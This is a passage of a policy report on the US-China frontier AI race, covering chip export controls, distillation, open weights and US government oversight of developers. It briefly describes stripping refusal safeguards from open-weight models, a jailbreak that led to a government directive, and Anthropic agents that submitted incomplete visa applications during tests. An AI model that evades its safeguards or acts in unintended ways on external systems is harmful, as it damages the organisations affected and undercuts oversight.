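Developers in other countries are behind those in the United States and China, with the partial exception of Google DeepMind's staff in London. The table gives Stanford HAI's figures for 2025. A dash means the published ranking omits that country, so its true figure may be above zero.

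| Country | Notable models | Private AI investment | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | $285.9 billion | 1,953 |
| China | 30 | $12.4 billion | 161 |
| Britain | 1 | $5.9 billion | 172 |
| France | 1 | $4.4 billion | 84 |
| Canada | 1 | $4.3 billion | 79 |
| Israel | – | $3.6 billion | 64 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | $2.0 billion | – |
| South Korea | 5 | $1.8 billion | 59 |
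| Japan | – | $1.1 billion | 56 |

Britain's count of one model understates its role in frontier research, because Google DeepMind's work on the Gemini models is apparently counted as American.

Mistral, an independent French developer, has annualised revenue of about $400 million, against $19 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's latest figures, which date from early 2026 or before. Without far more money from investors or the state, Mistral cannot buy as much compute as they do. Canada has only one notable model, but Stanford HAI counts about 31,000 AI authors and inventors there, nearly as many as in Britain. In 2025, however, more AI authors and inventors left Canada than moved there.

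South Korea made more notable models than all of Europe, with less than a third of Britain's private investment. It also has more AI patents per person than any other country, and its companies produce much of the specialised memory for AI chips. Israel attracts twice as much investment as South Korea but has no model in the ranking. Japan has none either, and its most visible role at the frontier is financial, through SoftBank's share in Stargate. These figures are enough to rank the countries roughly, but not to estimate how many months behind each one is.

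The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are important mainly as investors and hosts of data centres. Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company Humain agreed on $5 billion of AI infrastructure in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX is a partner in Stargate. Both countries also want to develop AI themselves, though neither has a model in the ranking. They gained more AI researchers than they lost in 2025, and AI World lists Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2019, among the institutions that stood out at NeurIPS that year.

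Both are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, yet they help pay for American AI and house some of its computers. This makes it harder to describe the competition as one between democracies and autocracies.

### A few leaders and many challengers

A few companies account for a much larger share of frontier development in the United States than in China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made 38 notable models in 2025, equal to about three-quarters of the American total. Alibaba made 11 of China's 30, DeepSeek four, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai three each. The lead among Chinese companies on the ECI also changed hands at least four times between July 2025 and July 2026.

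Gul sees this breadth as a strength. If one or two Chinese companies fail, others can keep China near the frontier, and a strong new model may come from a company that few foreigners were watching. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese companies may also overtake American ones in particular fields, as ByteDance has perhaps begun to do in video generation with Seedance.

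These examples are weaker evidence about the frontier. Customers on OpenRouter choose models partly by price, and a company can lead in video without having a strong general-purpose model. Having many companies also divides China's scarce resources. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian, and private investment in all Chinese AI companies that year was less than OpenAI's spending on compute. Pooling chips and people might bring one Chinese company closer to the frontier, but would sacrifice the competition that now drives them all.

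The difference also affects any attempt to slow development. An agreement among three companies would cover most frontier AI development in the United States. In China, several other companies could take the leading company's place within months if it held back.

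## Chips, copying and open release

Every Chinese developer near the frontier is short of advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). The American lead of six or seven months seems small given that advantage. Chinese developers have kept the gap small partly by renting or smuggling American chips and partly by training their models on the answers of American models. In the second half of 2026, the US government and American companies stepped up efforts to block both.

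### From chip design to training run

Chinese companies can design AI chips, the most powerful of which are Huawei's Ascend chips, but manufacturing them is harder. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but the Dutch company ASML does not ship its EUV machines to China. SMIC, China's main foundry, uses older machines and prints some layers several times to get finer patterns, which adds cost and creates more chances for defects. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

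Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea share the market with Micron of the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

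Developers connect thousands of finished chips into a cluster. During training, the chips work on different parts of the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so slow connections waste the power of fast chips. Huawei has long experience with telecommunications networks and makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Even so, its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

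A training run also needs software that works reliably for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek optimised V4, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips. People cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say it is now training V5 on them. If V5 succeeds, it will be strong evidence that Chinese developers can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

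### How much computing power China has

Huawei will ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). Chip counts overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

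Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would have 11 times as much memory but still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

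These forecasts could prove too low if Chinese factories improve quickly. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to UDN. Analysts think China will need at least ten years to match today's EUV machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was a shortage of production capacity, which he expected to ease in about five years. Both Liang and the analysts could be right, because SMIC can use older machines to make fairly good chips well before it can make enough of those chips.

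China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on whether analysts count chips by location or by user. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. China therefore has about 14% as much as the United States, matching the research firm Bernstein's estimate for 2025.

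Counting by location leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

### What more electricity can do

Huawei's chips appear to need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment at the Horinger site, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Huawei's figure is over 60% higher, though some of the difference may come from networking and other equipment outside the servers.

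China can supply the extra power. According to Heffernan, it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Heffernan also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so the country would run out of these chips long before it ran out of power for them. This is evidence against Heffernan's conclusion that energy will settle the contest.

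Electricity may matter more in the United States. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028, a gap nearly 300 times Horinger's supply. American companies could then have more chips than they can power, which would reduce their advantage.

### American export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its main controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own. BIS justified the controls by citing the chips' military importance.

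The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, the computing power of a chip relative to its size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM and on more chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

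Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed that decision in the summer. In August 2025 the Chinese government warned Chinese companies against buying it, citing security and quality concerns.

The H200, a much stronger chip, followed a similar course. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for selling it to China. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and Chinese buyers had to make the chips available for independent testing in the United States. China then effectively blocked imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. According to UDN, senior Chinese officials found the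 remark insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

China gave up a great deal of computing power by doing so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Part of China's shortage in 2026 therefore results from its own policy.

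### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also use the best American chips by renting them over the internet from data centres outside China. The 2023 rules banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules were not explicit about whether this included a chip that a data centre in Malaysia owned and a Chinese company used remotely. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

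On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run requires.

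The rule also applies when a foreign company trains a model on such chips and supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. To make smuggling harder, BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

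BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. It now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* questions whether the department will, and notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding on licences and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

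### Whether the controls work

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips are usually in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. If the government enforces the rule, ChinaTalk expects it to add about six months to the American lead in computing power, though the lead in capability may not grow by the same amount.

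Some effects are already visible. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow down. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips, so the shortage will affect smaller developers first.

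The delay to GLM-5.5, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is weaker evidence, because the rule took effect on 19 November and is unlikely to be the main reason the company missed its November date. One of the people who described the delay to Reuters blamed it partly on better protection against distillation. The rule may explain why the release could now slip into 2027.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power at the time. Trade records also suggest that the quantities are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

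Critics argue that export controls help China in the long run by creating a market for its own chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that such controls have rarely stopped a technology from eventually spreading. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026).

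A larger share of the market does not necessarily mean more computing power. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese chips to grow by a little over 83%. If their share doubles over the same period, the whole market must shrink by about 8%. Chinese chips are also weaker than the ones they replace. So far they have made up for much of the loss of American chips, while American companies have continued to expand.

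It is also hard to say how much of the substitution the controls caused. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed them, and it has told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. China might have switched to domestic chips without the American controls, though they gave it a good reason to do it faster.

The evidence supports the controls for the next two or three years, because Chinese factories cannot yet replace the chips that China can no longer buy. The critics' case depends more on the 2030s, by which time guaranteed demand may have helped Huawei, SMIC and CXMT build an industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

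### What distillation can and cannot copy

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of tasks and records its answers, along with its reasoning if that is visible. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. According to SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, one Chinese company has an American model review answers from the company's model and suggest corrections, then repeats the process.

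Distillation can transfer problem-solving methods, programming skills, tool use and writing style. It transfers only what appears in the original model's answers, so the copy misses abilities that the questions do not bring out and reasoning that the company hides. The follower still needs its own chips, engineers and a capable model to train on those answers.

American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but pre-training a frontier model takes trillions. A few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve post-training, but they are too few to replace pre-training.

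### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that suspected distillers had sent its Claude models nearly 200 million requests, according to The Business Times. It blamed several Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI has also accused people linked to Moonshot of distillation.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly hid the origin of their requests by sending them through resellers known as transfer stations, and shared premium subscriptions among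 teams of developers.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture. China's embassy called accusations that Moonshot had used distillation attacks and restricted chips "entirely unfounded". Several other leading Chinese developers also deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had come out that January, so DeepSeek could have used those two only for later models or updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use, and Claude Fable 5, which came out only weeks before Kimi K3 and so could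 have affected only the last stages of its training.

The companies may still be at fault despite these problems. Reuters found evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). The evidence that distillation happens is much stronger than the evidence that it is central to Chinese development.

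The Institute for Progress has tried to measure how much distillation matters. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months on the ECI, but puts the actual lead at about six and a half. It attributes the difference, also about six and a half months, to distillation. Published research, returning researchers and more efficient engineering could also explain some of that difference, so it is better read as an upper estimate of distillation's effect.

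People inside DeepSeek reportedly make a lower estimate. According to a source cited by SBS, they think the gap would grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. This implies that distillation narrows the gap by three to six months. The nine-month forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* probably comes from the same estimate.

American companies are now making distillation harder. Chinese developers told the news site The Information that American models give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. Some answers may contain unusual word choices so that the American company can recognise its output in another model. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could also give worse answers to honest customers who use a model heavily.

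If only some companies protect their models from copying, this may mainly change which models Chinese developers copy. Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, according to a person cited by The Business Times.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Publishing a model's weights makes more sense for a company that is short of chips. Customers can run the model on their own hardware, so it can spread without the developer supplying all the computing power. Foreign customers who don't want to send data to China can also keep that data on their own machines. Chinese companies have less revenue to lose by giving models away. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

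Publicity is another reason to release models openly. Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are not profitable, and Hindustan Times reports that they must keep releasing new models to raise money. Open release can also help China's chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the growth of efficient open-weight models to the shortage of chips, and notes that Chinese chips already run popular models. Outside programmers can adapt a published model to those chips without asking its developer.

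Open release has some advantages for safety. Independent researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, look for hidden behaviour and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Governments can test a rival country's model without depending on its developer. But working out a model's intentions from its billions of weights is still very difficult, and developers often publish the weights without the training data.

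The main danger of open release is that users can remove the safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from its weights, and anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing, which costs far less than building the model. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs that users can leave out. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and it cannot close their accounts or make them install a correction.

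The size of the best models offers some protection. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, more than 17 H100s can hold in memory. An individual criminal probably doesn't own that much hardware but could rent it, and smaller models usually gain similar abilities later.

Open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, so software companies have about that long to fix the flaws a new closed model can find. Distillation could shorten this period if a Chinese developer copies an ability without the safeguards and publishes the resulting model.

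### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap faster than distillation. The weights are computer files, and a thief who copied them would have the whole model, including abilities its developer had restricted or kept secret. The thief would not need to repeat pre-training, but would still need chips to run the model and researchers to build the next one.

Little is publicly known about attempts to steal model weights. The best-known case is a leak from 2023, when Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files he allegedly took described Google's AI chips and data centres, not model weights. These cases are little guide to how often intelligence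 services succeed, because thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose a theft.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put advanced model weights under export control, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A licensing rule would have done little to prevent theft anyway, so protecting weights depends mainly on the companies' own security.

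### How long a lead can last

Blocking distillation affects development sooner than blocking access to chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, that measures against distillation affect post-training, and therefore the next few releases. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the large pre-training runs for flagship models, so the full effect of the November rule may not be visible until well into 2027.

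The estimates from DeepSeek and the Institute for Progress suggest that American companies would lead by nine to 13 months if they could stop distillation completely. Tighter chip controls could extend that lead, but new routes for smuggling or distillation would shorten it. China may need years to build a competitive chip industry, so the United States would have to renew even a 13-month lead repeatedly with better models.

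A theft could immediately end a company's lead in a single model. A company can prevent distillation, though not theft, by keeping its best model internal. But it then earns nothing from selling access, and outside researchers cannot test the model for dangers.

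## American companies and their government

Managers at American companies decide which frontier models to build, and investors and customers pay for them. The government promotes the industry, buys from it and tests its products. In June 2026 it also cut off access to two models that were already in use. It did so without a law written for that purpose, and most of its other dealings with developers rest on voluntary agreements.

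### Who controls the companies

At each company, executives divide compute among training, research and customers, and decide when a model is ready for release. The board can overrule or dismiss them. Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

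OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce that duty.

A board's legal powers may also have little effect in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

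Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Google also competes with it. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in May 2026, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks to their business, but their managers also face more pressure to keep revenue growing.

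No federal law requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes laws in some states that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Congress is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would impose similar duties.

### The government as promoter

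The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen America's position abroad. The actions include issuing data centre permits faster, cutting regulations, and exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. The plan also supports research into how models work and how to control them. Parts of it have support from both parties. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many recommendations in an earlier congressional report, such as more computing power for researchers and better AI evaluations, matched the plan. But as a policy document, the plan cannot change the law or provide money by itself.

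The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a state programme. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where AI models will help with research in fields such as fusion and materials science. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mission mainly applies AI to science and depends on private companies for the best general-purpose models. The order's comparison of the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is therefore misleading if it suggests that the state is building its own frontier model.

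### The government as customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic received the full amount in one year, that would be only about 1% of its annualised revenue of $19 billion. The Pentagon's spending alone therefore gives it little power over developers.

The government has more power through its influence on a company's other customers. LBC reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. This can stop defence contractors from using a company's products in their military work, so the company could lose far more than one contract. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

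Defence officials argued that an elected government should decide how to use the tools it buys, within the law. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without human oversight, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. Both arguments have some force. A company should not set military policy, but it has little room to object if the government can punish it for refusing certain uses. Competition weakens its position further. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said its contract contained similar limits.

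### The government as tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to new models before release. CAISI cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

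Trump gave other agencies a larger role on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI and security. Developers can voluntarily submit a model for evaluation. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Classified tests determine the threshold for this designation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The agency that houses CAISI has only a consulting role in designing the framework.

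The administration nearly abandoned the order. Trump cancelled the signing of a similar draft in May after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Both versions state that they do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models.

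The administration finished the testing framework by early August but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. It makes sense to keep particular weaknesses secret, since attackers could use them, but secrecy about the standards is harder to justify because it prevents outsiders from telling how demanding the tests were.

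### The government as gatekeeper

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department stopped the use of two Anthropic models by sending the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the directive.

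American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group of organisations.

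Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By the company's account, officials described one narrow method, essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The Commerce Department reportedly acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so its reported warning is harder to dismiss as an attack by a competitor. But Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and the directive didn't include enough detail to show how serious it was.

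The government first let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports the terms, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

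*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had thus approved a model without a formal approval system. Developers now have good reason to treat voluntary testing as nearly compulsory, because they know the Commerce Department can shut off a model within hours. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to the government choosing a company's customers. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The June directive had no published standard, so other developers could learn little from it about how to avoid the same treatment.

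### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks or enters computer systems in unintended ways
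- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any problems fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The Accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also has no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the audit covers. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit or delay a release after a bad one.

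The promises could still have some legal effect. American law forbids companies to mislead consumers or investors, so a company that falsely claimed to have these controls could face a lawsuit or an investigation. The Accord also gives boards a written record of problems, which would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance after an accident. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step that leaves important questions open.

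The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but competition law limits agreements between rivals. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A voluntary agreement to slow down could therefore expose the companies to lawsuits unless Congress gave them legal protection.

The companies had made little visible progress by early December. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to put minimum standards for the controls in place and will "aim" to hold a first board committee review. These dates make it easier to check whether a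 company has done what it promised, but there is still no penalty for missing them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks among the external participants, although he had reportedly dismissed the May draft as something "doomers wanted".

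*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological dangers, and control of models and accountability for them. It has 120 days to report to Trump, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027.

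So far the Force can only advise, though some of its members have strong powers in their own agencies. The FTC, for example, is among the regulators investigating alleged harms from AI. Clayton has said the public wants the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He is considering requiring developers to report incidents, and cited as an example Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Officials told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

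Mandatory reporting would be a larger change than anything in the Accord, because companies could no longer choose which failures to report to the government. It would probably need legislation to last, since a later president could dissolve the Force as easily as Trump created it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a long-term strategy authorised by Congress.

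### Proposals for a state-led project

Some people want the government to go further and lead frontier development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at every kind of mental work. The government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give AI goods the highest priority in defence supply. The commission did not call for the government to take over the companies, but other proposals would do so or merge the leading laboratories into a single project.

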